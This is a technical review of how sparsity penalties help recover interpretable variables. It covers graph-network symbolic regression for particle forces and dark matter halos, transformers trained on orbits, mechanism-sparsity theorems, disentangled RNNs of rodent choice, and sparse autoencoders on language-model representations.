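The constant 0.435 should not be in the formula. At distances below about 0.3, it exceeds the largest possible value of Δx + Δy. The formula therefore has roughly the right shape but is wrong for close pairs, where the forces are largest and accuracy matters most.

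As in the first study, prediction error did not indicate which networks had recovered the force. On the charges, L1 had the lowest error of the five versions, 18.06, but one of its components failed the test. The bottleneck and pruned networks recovered both components, with errors of 19.12 and 19.40. The unpenalised network recovered neither component, though its error of 18.20 was lower than theirs.

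### Dark matter, where there is no known force to compare with

When we know a simulation's law, we can check a component against it, but we don't need the method to discover anything. Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem with no known answer, the dark matter simulation from the first section. The simulation contains 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called *halos*, and the network predicts the density around each halo relative to the average density of the universe. It received each halo's mass, position and velocity, and passed messages between halos within roughly 150 million light years of each other.

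Cranmer and colleagues fitted a formula to the one message component that the L1 penalty left in use and another to the node function, combined the two, and fitted the constants again to the original data. The result for a halo of mass M is

relative density = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)

where e is the sum over its neighbours of

(C₄ + neighbour's mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

They compared the new formula with a hand-designed one that uses the halo's own mass and the total mass within 20 distance units. The mean absolute error was 0.0882 for the new formula, 0.121 for the hand-designed one, and 0.421 for always predicting the same value. When they repeated the analysis without masses, they found a similar formula that uses the neighbours' relative speeds in place of their masses. Its error was 0.120, about the same as that of the hand-designed formula, which does use masses.

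Cranmer and colleagues interpret the sum as an influence that declines with distance, and the fitted exponent, C₇ = 20.3, makes that decline very abrupt. A neighbour's weight is 89% of its maximum when the neighbour is 10% closer than the distance at which the weight falls to half, and 13% when it is 10% farther. The new formula resembles the hand-made one, which counts all mass within a fixed radius and none outside it. It differs in having a softer edge, a radius fitted to the data, a contribution from each neighbour that does not depend on the neighbour's mass, and a different role for the halo's own mass.

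The comparison somewhat favours the new formula, because it has seven fitted constants, while the hand-made one has only three and uses a radius chosen in advance. Seven constants are unlikely to overfit over 200,000 halos, but a hand-made formula with a fitted radius might have done better than 0.121.

Since no true formula is available, Cranmer and colleagues tested whether theirs extrapolates. They removed the 20% of halos in the densest regions, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula of the same form. All its constants, fitted to the reduced data, were within about 5% of their earlier values.

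| | Error on the halos used for training | Error on the densest regions |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate on the kind of halo it was trained on, but its error more than doubled in denser regions, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. This is good evidence that the formula describes a relationship that holds beyond the training data, but weaker evidence about what the message component means. For the particles, we can identify a component as a force because we can compare it with a known force. For the halos, we can say only that a single sum over neighbours, together with the halo's own mass, predicts the density well.

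### Accurate orbits without a force law

The graph network's success depends on more than the penalty, as we can see from networks that predict motion well without adding up messages. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and the sun over time and predicted the next positions, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

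They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. Next, they trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to five separate samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

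Vafa and colleagues examined how the transformer generalises when it learns a new task, while the linear fits in the particle experiments measure whether the force is already present in the messages. The models also receive different information. The graph network receives the masses and learns from true accelerations, so it only has to divide a net force among the neighbours. The transformer receives only positions. Because the planets are much lighter than the sun, a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer has little chance to learn one of the two masses in Newton's formula. This may explain some of the errors in the fitted laws, but not the missing distance.

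Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the transformer learn a separate vector for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that, in the published model, the best linear fit recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Distances and forces are hard to compute without accurate positions.

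They trained smaller transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun of constant mass, and used the coordinates directly. To stop errors from building up over many steps, they added noise to the past positions during training. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use, and searched its layers for linear combinations that matched either the force or the shape of the orbit:

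| Past positions available | Best R² for the force | Best R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to determine the next one under Newton's laws, but fitting an ellipse to only two points is difficult. With 100 positions, a network can fit the ellipse and continue along it instead of computing forces. This predicted better because noise in individual positions matters less. Here too, the more accurate network represented the force less well.

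Liu and colleagues obtained the force without a sparsity penalty, by removing the information that made another solution possible. Their method requires knowing what to look for, since they searched every layer for the direction that best matched the force.

The sum in the graph network has a similar effect. The node function receives only the sum of the messages, so the edge function has to encode each neighbour's influence in a form that still works after addition. The same edge function also has to work for every pair. These two constraints lead to the linear relation at the start of this section. An L1 penalty imposes neither constraint. It can reduce the number of components in a transformer, but the remaining ones could just as well describe an ellipse, which also needs only a few numbers.

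Summing the messages is not enough by itself. The unpenalised graph network summed its messages too, but its R² was close to zero in all eight simulations. The network also needed a limit on the number of message components, which either a bottleneck or a penalty can provide. Some later work, such as *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), uses the bottleneck, typically restricting messages to one or two components before searching for a formula.

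## When a single component can be read on its own

In the previous section's linear fits, a message component counted as a match if it was any weighted sum of the true force components. For example, the L1 network's largest component for springs in the plane was about 0.30f_x + 0.68f_y. We can't read the force along x from this number alone. A second component with a different mixture would let us solve for f_x and f_y, but only if we knew the weights in both mixtures, and here we know them only because the simulator provides the true force.

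A network can recover the true variables in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the true variables only have to lie in the *span* of the surviving components, meaning that each variable can be written as a linear combination of them. In the stronger sense, the network also recovers the *axes*, so each true variable has its own component, though the components may differ from the variables in order, sign and scale.

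If we know the true variables, we can test the span by regressing each variable on all the surviving components together, and the axes by comparing each variable with the single component that matches it best. Suppose f_x and f_y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the components are f_x + f_y and f_x − f_y. Regressing f_x on both components gives an R² of 1, while the best single component gives only 0.5. The span test also catches duplicates such as 2f_y and 3f_y, because the R² for f_x is then 0.

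### Which axes an L1 penalty favours

A force of length 1 at angle θ has components cos θ and sin θ, so its L1 norm is |cos θ| + |sin θ|. If all directions are equally likely, each term averages 2/π, so the mean L1 norm is 4/π, or about 1.27. Rotating the axes shifts θ, but all angles remain equally likely. The mean is therefore 4/π for every rotation, and the penalty does not favor the x and y axes over any others.

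In the particle simulations, Cranmer and colleagues drew the starting positions and velocities from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, and the strength of the force between two particles does not depend on the pair's orientation. We should therefore expect axes at arbitrary angles, and the printed formulas are consistent with this. The spring component above points about 66 degrees away from the x axis, and an L1 network trained by Tan and colleagues had a component along Δx + Δy, at 45 degrees.

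If every force acts along x or along y, never both, the penalty favours the aligned axes, because rotating them by 45 degrees raises the L1 norm of a unit force from 1 to 1.41, as with the vector (1, 0) in the first section. But the penalty can also favour the wrong axes. If the x and y parts of the force are always 1 or −1, the same rotation lowers the norm from 2 to 1.41, for example by turning (1, 1) into (1.41, 0).

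| Forces | Mean L1 norm, aligned axes | Mean L1 norm, axes rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, all directions equally likely | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Length 1, along one axis at a time | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both parts always 1 or −1 | 2 | 1.41 |

An L1 penalty favours the axes on which individual inputs are sparsest, whether or not those axes are the true variables. Sparsity across the whole dataset can leave the right number of components, but determining their axes also requires each input to use only some of those components. The particle forces are sparse only across the dataset.

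### Sparse influences instead of sparse values

When the variables' values don't single out any axes, the way the variables influence each other still might. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) work out when this is enough. Their running example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. The true variables are the positions of these three objects, but the network receives only the images and the *actions*, which here are commands to the robot's wheels.

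Each position depends on its own past. The robot's position also depends on the action and on the tree, which the robot can bump into, and the ball's position also depends on the robot and the tree. We can draw each of these influences as an arrow in a graph, and *mechanism sparsity* means that this graph has few arrows. The positions themselves don't need to be sparse, and all three can be far from zero in every image.

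Accurate prediction doesn't determine the axes here either. Lachapelle and colleagues show this with a rotation, and a small case is enough to see it. Take two variables that change at each time step according to

z₁ ← 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + a + noise

z₂ ← 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂ + noise

where a is the action and the two noises are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the difference d = z₁ − z₂ then follow

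s ← 0.8s + a + noise

d ← 0.2d + a + noise

and their noises are independent too. A network that uses s and d can predict the images just as well. The original variables need one arrow from the action and four arrows over time, while the sum and difference need two of each. Penalising arrows from the action therefore favours the original variables, but penalising arrows over time favours the mixture, and so does penalising the total (five against four). Sparsity helps only under further conditions.

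### What the theorem guarantees

Let z be the true variables and ẑ the learned components. Suppose the learned model fits the data perfectly and its graph has no more arrows from actions than the true graph. Under the conditions listed below, after a suitable reordering of the components,

∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ = 0 whenever some action influences zᵢ but not zⱼ

Component j does not contribute to true variable i if an action can change variable i without changing variable j. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) gave this rule for cases where a matrix relates the true variables to the learned ones. The 2026 version also covers nonlinear relations. If the rule removes every mixture, each true variable is an invertible function of a single component.

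The proof compares how the two models' log-probabilities for the next state respond to an action. If H is the matrix of responses in the true model, Ĥ is the one in the learned model, and J contains the derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ, then

Ĥ = JᵀH

A missing arrow forces a zero in H or Ĥ. If J mixes variables that respond to different actions, Ĥ generally has more non-zero entries than H, so the learned graph must have extra arrows. Limiting the number of arrows therefore rules out such mixtures.

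A similar theorem uses arrows that represent influence over time. Under this theorem, component j has no part in variable i if something influences variable i but not variable j, or if variable i influences something that variable j does not.

The main conditions are demanding:

- The researcher knows the number of true variables in advance, and the function that turns them into observations is smooth and invertible.
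- The variables influence each other only from one time step to the next, never within a step.
- The learned model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data and perfect training.
- The influences vary enough, a condition that Lachapelle and colleagues call *sufficient influence*.

The influences have to vary, because otherwise mixing the variables can remove an arrow. Suppose an action of size a shifts z₁ by a and z₂ by 2a. The combination 2z₁ − z₂ then never responds to the action, so a representation that uses it as a component can have one fewer arrow even though it mixes the variables. If the shifts are a and a² instead, every fixed combination of the two responds to the action, so mixing them removes no arrow. The arrows over time in the example with s and d fail because the influences there are linear and never change.

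Failing one of these conditions removes the guarantee. A graph with too few distinguishing arrows does less damage, since the theorem still says which variables may remain mixed. With the other conditions in place, the scene with the tree, robot and ball gives:

| Arrows used | What the learned components recover |
|---|---|
| One action that moves only the robot | The robot has its own component; the other components may mix all three positions |
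| Three actions, each moving a different pair of objects | All three positions separately |
| The arrows over time described above | All three positions separately |
| The same, plus an arrow from ball to robot | The tree separately; robot and ball stay mixed |

In the last row, the robot follows the ball, so the two have the same influences and influence the same things. More generally, recovery over time is complete if each variable depends on its own past and no two variables influence each other in both directions.

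Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien note that this usually separates an object's position from those of other objects, but does not determine which axes describe that position. The same reasoning applies to the particles, because the x and y parts of a force depend on the same masses and distance, so sparse influences offer little help in telling them apart.

### Span and axes in the simulated tests

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with a variational autoencoder that also learns a probability for every possible arrow. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of arrows, and training must keep it below a limit. This is an L1 constraint on the graph, with no L1 penalty on the values. The limit starts high enough to allow every arrow and falls during the first half of training, which gives the network time to adjust.

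The span score is the correlation between each true variable and its best linear prediction from all the components. The axis score is the average absolute correlation between each true variable and the single component matched with it. The table shows both scores for randomly generated graphs in which only actions influence the variables.

| Share of possible arrows present | Span, no limit on arrows | Axes, no limit | Span, with limit | Axes, with limit |
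|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Without the limit, the span was often recovered almost completely, but the individual axes were not. An even mixture of two variables would give an axis score of 0.7. The limit helped most when a moderate share of the arrows was present. With only 10% of the arrows, some variables may not respond to any action. With 90%, nearly every action moves nearly every variable, so few actions help distinguish one variable from another.

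The sufficient influence condition also mattered. Limiting the number of arrows raised the axis score from 0.70 to 0.98 on one dataset that met the condition, and from 0.62 to 0.86 on a similar dataset that violated it. On another dataset that violated the condition and had only arrows over time, the limit gave no improvement. For these comparisons, Lachapelle and colleagues set the limit to the true number of arrows, which a researcher with real data wouldn't know. They also tried setting the limit automatically, without using the true variables, and this gave reasonable limits, though not always the best ones.

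### Disentangled recurrent networks

*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a recurrent network to study what a rat keeps track of when it repeatedly chooses between a left and a right option whose chances of reward drift over time. The network predicts the rat's next choice from its past choices and rewards. All information carried from one trial to the next passes through five latent variables, and training penalises both these variables and the influences between them.

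Each latent variable passes through a noisy channel, which multiplies the value by a learned constant m and adds Gaussian noise of a learned size σ. Each channel incurs the Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier for random messages. The penalty is zero when m = 0 and σ = 1. The channel is then *closed*, meaning that only noise gets through. Channels that carry useful information typically end up with m near 1 and σ well below 1.

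Each latent variable has its own small update network, and every input to that network (the last choice, the last reward and each latent variable) passes through another channel with its own penalty. The full loss is the prediction error plus β times the sum of all the penalties. Closing a variable's own channel removes the variable, while closing an input channel to its update network removes that input's direct influence on the variable.

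To check the method against known variables, Miller and colleagues simulated 1,000 sessions of 500 trials with each of two artificial decision-makers. One used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running average of the rewards from each option, Q_left and Q_right. After a left choice,

Q_left ← 0.7 × Q_left + 0.3 × reward

and Q_right stays the same. After training, two of the network's five latent variables had open channels. They closely followed Q_left and Q_right, apart from being centred on 0 instead of 0.5, and each changed only after choices of its own option.

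The cost on inputs gives a reason for these axes. Suppose the network stored the sum S and the difference D of the two averages. After a left choice, the sum would become

S ← 0.85S − 0.15D + 0.3 × reward

so its update rule would need D as an input, and the rule for D would need S. With separate averages, both of these channels can stay closed.

The other decision-maker, a version of *actor-critic* learning, also has two variables. V is a running average of reward regardless of the choice, and Θ is the current preference for one option over the other. The update of V depends only on reward, while the update of Θ depends on choice, reward and V. The network again kept two latent variables. One received only the reward, as V does. The other received the choice, the reward and the latent variable that matched V, so the network also recovered the direction of influence, from V to Θ.

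These results support interpreting each axis on its own, since each simulated variable had its own latent variable. But the simulated decision-makers suited the method because they had only two variables each and short update rules.

### What the networks found in rats

For the rats there are no true variables to compare with, so Miller and colleagues compared their networks with a model that researchers had built by hand for the same data. That model has a fast reward-seeking component, a slower one that repeats past choices, and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy. Across 20 rats, networks with β = 0.003 predicted unseen sessions about as well as this model, and those with β = 0.001 did slightly better.

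They show how the solution for one rat changed with the penalty strength:

| β | Latent variables in use | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Mixes reward-seeking with repetition |
| 0.01 | 2 | A fast variable that is still mixed, and a slower one for repetition |
| 0.003 | 3 | Fast reward-seeking, slower repetition, and a much slower variable that changes how the other two update |

With the strongest penalty, a researcher would find one readable variable and might mistake it for a single process. A weaker penalty shows that the variable combined at least two processes. The meaning of a surviving component can therefore change with the penalty strength, even when the component is easy to read at every setting. Miller and colleagues recommend training several networks at each of several strengths and inspecting them all.

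The slowest variable also differs from its counterpart in the hand-built model, where the slow component affects the choice directly and does not change the other update rules. Both models predict well, so behavioural data alone may not be enough to identify which mechanism the rat uses. Miller and colleagues say their most important limitation is the lack of any guarantee that the network has found that mechanism, and they treat its output as a hypothesis.

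Brain recordings can provide a further test. In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) trained a disentangled RNN to predict choices, then froze it and trained a second network to predict dopamine responses from the first network's latent variables, along with the current choice and reward. In a simulation where the "dopamine" signal was the reward minus the Q-value of the chosen option, the second network used the same two latent variables as the first.

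They then used recordings from mice. The score for choices is a normalised likelihood, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | Choices (higher is better) | Squared error for dopamine (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled network | 0.602 | 1.655 |
| Hand-built Q-learning model, fitted to choices | 0.617 | 2.935 |
| Hand-built Q-learning model, fitted to dopamine | 0.5 | 1.672 |
| No memory of past trials | 0.5 | 2.218 |

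One set of latent variables served for both kinds of data, with slightly worse predictions of choices. The dopamine network again used the latent variables that predicted choices, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign of shared computation. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, although they had reopened the closed channels for this stage, a variable that the first network never used may carry little useful information. The lower error compared with the model without memory is more informative, although some of that improvement could come from information about the current choice.

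*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) applies the method to a harder task, in which people must learn a hidden structure and apply it to new versions of the task. The network trained first on simulated data from a hand-built model of human behaviour, then on data from 41 participants. Its few latent variables matched the abstract structure of the task. However, the hand-built model may have supplied some of that structure in the first stage, so the match is not independent evidence that people use these variables. The comparison with the participants' brain activity is still to come.

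### Whether sparse means understood

Even a component that represents exactly one variable may mean nothing to the person reading it. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers confuse sparsity with interpretability. They examined 16 works on finding equations from data, including Champion and colleagues', and concluded that all of them tied interpretability to compact formulas. Only two also required a known physical mechanism.

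One of their examples is a formula for how far the end of a beam moves under a force F:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as stiffening at large displacements. But if F is the hours a student spends studying and u is the test result, the same short formula has no obvious mechanism behind it. The engineer can interpret the bending formula only because they already know the mechanics, so they learn little from it.

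Kepler's laws of planetary motion are short and predict well, but Kepler could not say why they held. Newton explained them about 70 years later by deriving them from his mechanics and the law of gravity. Rowan and Doostan therefore propose a definition of interpretability that does not include sparsity. Under their definition, a learned model is interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured part of a model that does, such as the relation between force and deformation in a material.

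By this standard, the spring component is interpretable because we know what a force does in Newton's laws. The dark matter component is harder to defend as interpretable. Cranmer and colleagues found a formula for it that predicts well in denser regions, but its exponent of about 20 came from fitting the data, not from a physical principle. The recovery theorem doesn't solve this problem either. Even when every position has its own component, the components come in an arbitrary order and on arbitrary scales, so someone still has to work out which one represents the robot's position.

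Rowan and Doostan themselves give the best reply, which is that a short formula nobody understands yet might still be derived later, whereas a derivation is unlikely to produce the exact expression that a large neural network computes. Newton could check his theory against Kepler's laws because they were simple enough to derive from it. This defence applies only to formulas that could follow from deeper principles, and Rowan and Doostan doubt that sparsity adds much to purely empirical relations.

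A component that can be read on its own is also easier to test, even before anyone knows what it represents. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers can look for a signal in the brain that follows the same course as a latent variable. They can also set the variable to zero on some trials and use the network to predict what an animal would do if they silenced the corresponding neurons. This second test requires identifying the individual axes as well as the subspace they span, because zeroing a component that mixes two variables would disturb both.

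## Sparse autoencoders, where the active components change with the input

An L1 penalty can identify the right axes if each input uses only a few of them. The particle forces do not meet this condition, but researchers think the representations inside language models do. They study these representations with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They usually train the autoencoder on representations recorded from a finished language model, so the penalty does not change the language model itself.

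### More features than dimensions

A *feature* here is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose representation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A language model has to encode far more properties than its representation has components, but only a few of those properties apply to any one word.

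If feature directions had to be perpendicular, a representation with d components could hold only d features. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and the number grows exponentially with d. But a feature that is present then also registers slightly along the directions of others. This interference stays small when few features are present at once. The *superposition hypothesis* is that learned representations hold more than d features in this way.

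*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that features share directions more when they are active less often, in small networks that compress 40 features into 20 components and then reconstruct them. The share of features with a nearly exclusive direction fell from 26% when each feature was missing from 30% of inputs to 2% when each was missing from 60%.

Sparse autoencoders use per-input sparsity because dataset-wide sparsity would switch off the same components for every input and so throw features away. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 components on the Qwen3 language models, aiming for 80 or 160 active components per token (a word or part of a word).

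### Rebuilding a representation from two components

Let x be the representation. The encoder computes the component values f, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = (squared length of x − x̂) + λ × (L1 norm of f)

Each component's column of W_dec is a direction in the original representation. The columns usually have length 1, to close the rescaling loophole.

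Here is a hand-made autoencoder with four components, no biases and an input of three numbers:

| Component | Decoder column | Encoder weights | Value for x = (3, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −3/4, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (−4/3, 1, 0) | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |

The decoder computes 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2), so two active components rebuild x exactly. Components A, B and C with the values 3, 4 and 2 would rebuild it too, but their L1 norm is 9 rather than 7, so the penalty is lower for the version with two components.

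It also shrinks those two, as in soft thresholding. With λ = 1, lowering C to 1.5 and D to 4.5 reduces the loss from 7 to 6.5.

Bal measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by fixing which components were active for each of 5,000 new inputs and then adjusting only their values to minimise the reconstruction error. In an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. In a TopK autoencoder (described next), which has no L1 penalty, the error fell by 65% but the average value hardly changed (−0.05%). The L1 autoencoder's values were therefore generally too low, which matters when ranking components by size or raising an alarm when one passes a threshold.

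### Selecting components without shrinking them

When x = (1, 0, 0), which contains only the direction of A, the encoder in the example correctly gives A a value of 1 but wrongly gives D a value of 0.6, because the two directions overlap. A bias of −0.6 on every component would remove the false value but also lower every true value by 0.6. Newer versions avoid this by calculating whether a component is active separately from how large its value is.

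*TopK* autoencoders fix the number of active components:

1. Compute W_enc x + b_enc.
2. Keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero.
3. Set any negative value among those k to zero.
4. Decode, and train on the reconstruction error alone.

This loss does not reward smaller values. But a component that never makes the top k gets no training signal and can stay off permanently, so Bal, like others, adds a second loss term that trains such components to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Every input gets the same k, whether it is simple or complicated. A variant called BatchTopK instead keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active components can vary between inputs as long as it averages k.

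*Gated* autoencoders, introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compute two numbers per component:

1. Compute a gate value. The component is on if this value is positive.
2. Compute a size, using rescaled encoder weights and a separate bias.
3. Decode the sizes of the components that are on.
4. Apply the L1 penalty to the positive gate values only, and train those values to reconstruct x as well, so that the gates learn which components are useful.

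The penalty still shrinks the gate values, but the decoder uses the sizes, which carry no penalty.

*JumpReLU* autoencoders, which He and colleagues used, learn a threshold θ for each component:

1. Compute z = W_enc x + b_enc.
2. Pass each value of z on unchanged if it exceeds its threshold, and otherwise set it to zero.
3. Decode, and train on the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active components.

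A small change in θ usually doesn't change the number of active components, so this loss has no useful slope with respect to θ. Training instead uses a slope estimated from values near the threshold.

For the example, the versions give:

| Encoder | x = (3, 4, 2) | x = (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | C = 2, D = 5 | A = 1 |
| ReLU with biases of −0.6 | C = 1.4, D = 4.4 | A = 0.4 |
| TopK with k = 2 | C = 2, D = 5 | A = 1, D = 0.6 |
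| JumpReLU or gated, switching on above 0.8 | C = 2, D = 5 | A = 1 |

### Why random latent variables favour a fixed set

The Kullback–Leibler penalty from the section on choosing a penalty turns unused components into noise. Lu and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for a variational autoencoder to change its active components from input to input. If a component carries information for some inputs and noise for others, the noise makes the others harder to reconstruct. The decoder can prevent this by giving the component a weight of zero, but that turns the component off for every input. An L1 penalty avoids this problem because it keeps unused components near zero, where they have little effect on the reconstruction.

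One proposed hybrid multiplies each component's sampled value by 1 − σ, where σ is the size of that component's noise for the given input. σ is near 1 for an unused component, so the decoder receives almost nothing from it, and near 0 for a component in use, which passes through almost unchanged.

To test this, they generated points in 40 dimensions from three flat subspaces, each with four dimensions, and counted the active components for each subspace:

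| Method | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Subspace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dimension | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L1 penalty | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| TopK with k = 4 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Variational autoencoder | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The variational autoencoder used the same 13 components for every point, close to the 12 needed for the three subspaces together. TopK used only four components per point, but which four varied between points in the same subspace.

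On representations from a Pythia language model, the hybrid used an average of 22.5 components per input, compared with 38.2 for an L1 penalty, and had lower reconstruction error. But nobody knows the model's true features, and a sparse code with low reconstruction error can still use the wrong directions.

### Planting features to see whether they come back

Artificial data lets us check the learned directions against the true ones. The experimenter picks a set of feature directions, adds up a few of them at random to make each input, and trains an autoencoder on the sums alone. The usual score is the *cosine similarity* between a true direction and a decoder column, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A column halfway between two perpendicular features scores 0.71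 with each, so researchers typically count a feature as recovered only above 0.8 or 0.9. Some researchers allow one column to match several features, while *Beyond SAEs* (2026) pairs columns and features one to one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present in each input. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of components and the correct average number active. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of its components) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK recovering only three.

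In a second test, some features appeared in about one input in 16 and others in only one in 300,000, a spread closer to what researchers see in language models. All four autoencoders now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to its strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for other solutions. Reconstruction scores looked reasonable in all these cases and did not distinguish an autoencoder that had recovered almost every feature from one that had recovered almost none.

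### Too few or too many active components

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when the researcher sets the wrong number of active components. Their main test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average and some features more likely to occur together than others. BatchTopK autoencoders with 11 active components learned the features exactly. With five, every component mixed several features. With 18, some components were mixtures, but many were still correct.

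An autoencoder may mix features because doing so can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose feature P is present in 40% of inputs, with size 1, and the autoencoder has no component for it. The decoder's bias can add 0.4 of P to every reconstruction, which is the best constant guess. Suppose also that P is present in 70% of the inputs that contain another feature, Q. The best guess for those inputs is 0.7, so the autoencoder does better if Q's column includes an extra 0.3 of P. This lowers their average squared error along P from 0.30 to 0.21. If P is present in only 10% of the inputs with Q, the best addition is −0.3.

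The experiments showed this pattern in a model with five features, two of them present on average. The researchers started an autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of 1.8 active components instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. Columns gained a positive amount of features that tended to occur with their own feature, and a negative amount of features that tended not to. In a language model, the column for French poetry might include a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

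The wrong solution also reconstructs better. In the test with 50 features, the autoencoder limited to five active components had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the same limit built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active components, and the correct autoencoder would look worse on such a plot.

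When the limit started too low, at 2, and rose to 11 during training, many components stayed wrong, but they were learned correctly when it fell from 20 to 11. This is a reason to start with a loose limit and tighten it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number of active components, when the true features are unknown, by measuring how similar the decoder columns are to each other. Columns that mix in the same features point in similar directions, so the average absolute cosine between columns should be lowest near the correct number. In the artificial data, it was lowest at 11. For two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply below about 200, and the autoencoders also detected known concepts best at 200. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active components. For Gemma, however, the average was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so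 the measure is better at ruling out low settings than at choosing an exact one.

Korznikov and colleagues' test shows that setting the correct number of active components is not enough by itself. Their BatchTopK autoencoder used the correct number, but their test had 32 times as many features as dimensions, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main test had half as many features as dimensions. Language models probably resemble the harder case, with many more features than dimensions.

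Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, have since built a larger benchmark with planted features that overlap, co-occur and form hierarchies. It revealed another way autoencoders can lower reconstruction error without learning the features. Those with a more elaborate encoder, which picks components one after another, did so by exploiting interference between features.

### Matching a direction and having an effect

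A component's decoder column can have a good cosine similarity even if the encoder never activates the component. Bal's audit tests both the decoder and the encoder, using a small network that compresses 32 features into eight numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs, and the loss gives some features more weight than others. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten.

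Bal trained autoencoders with 128 components on the eight numbers and counted a feature as recovered if some column had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Method | Active components | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
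| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

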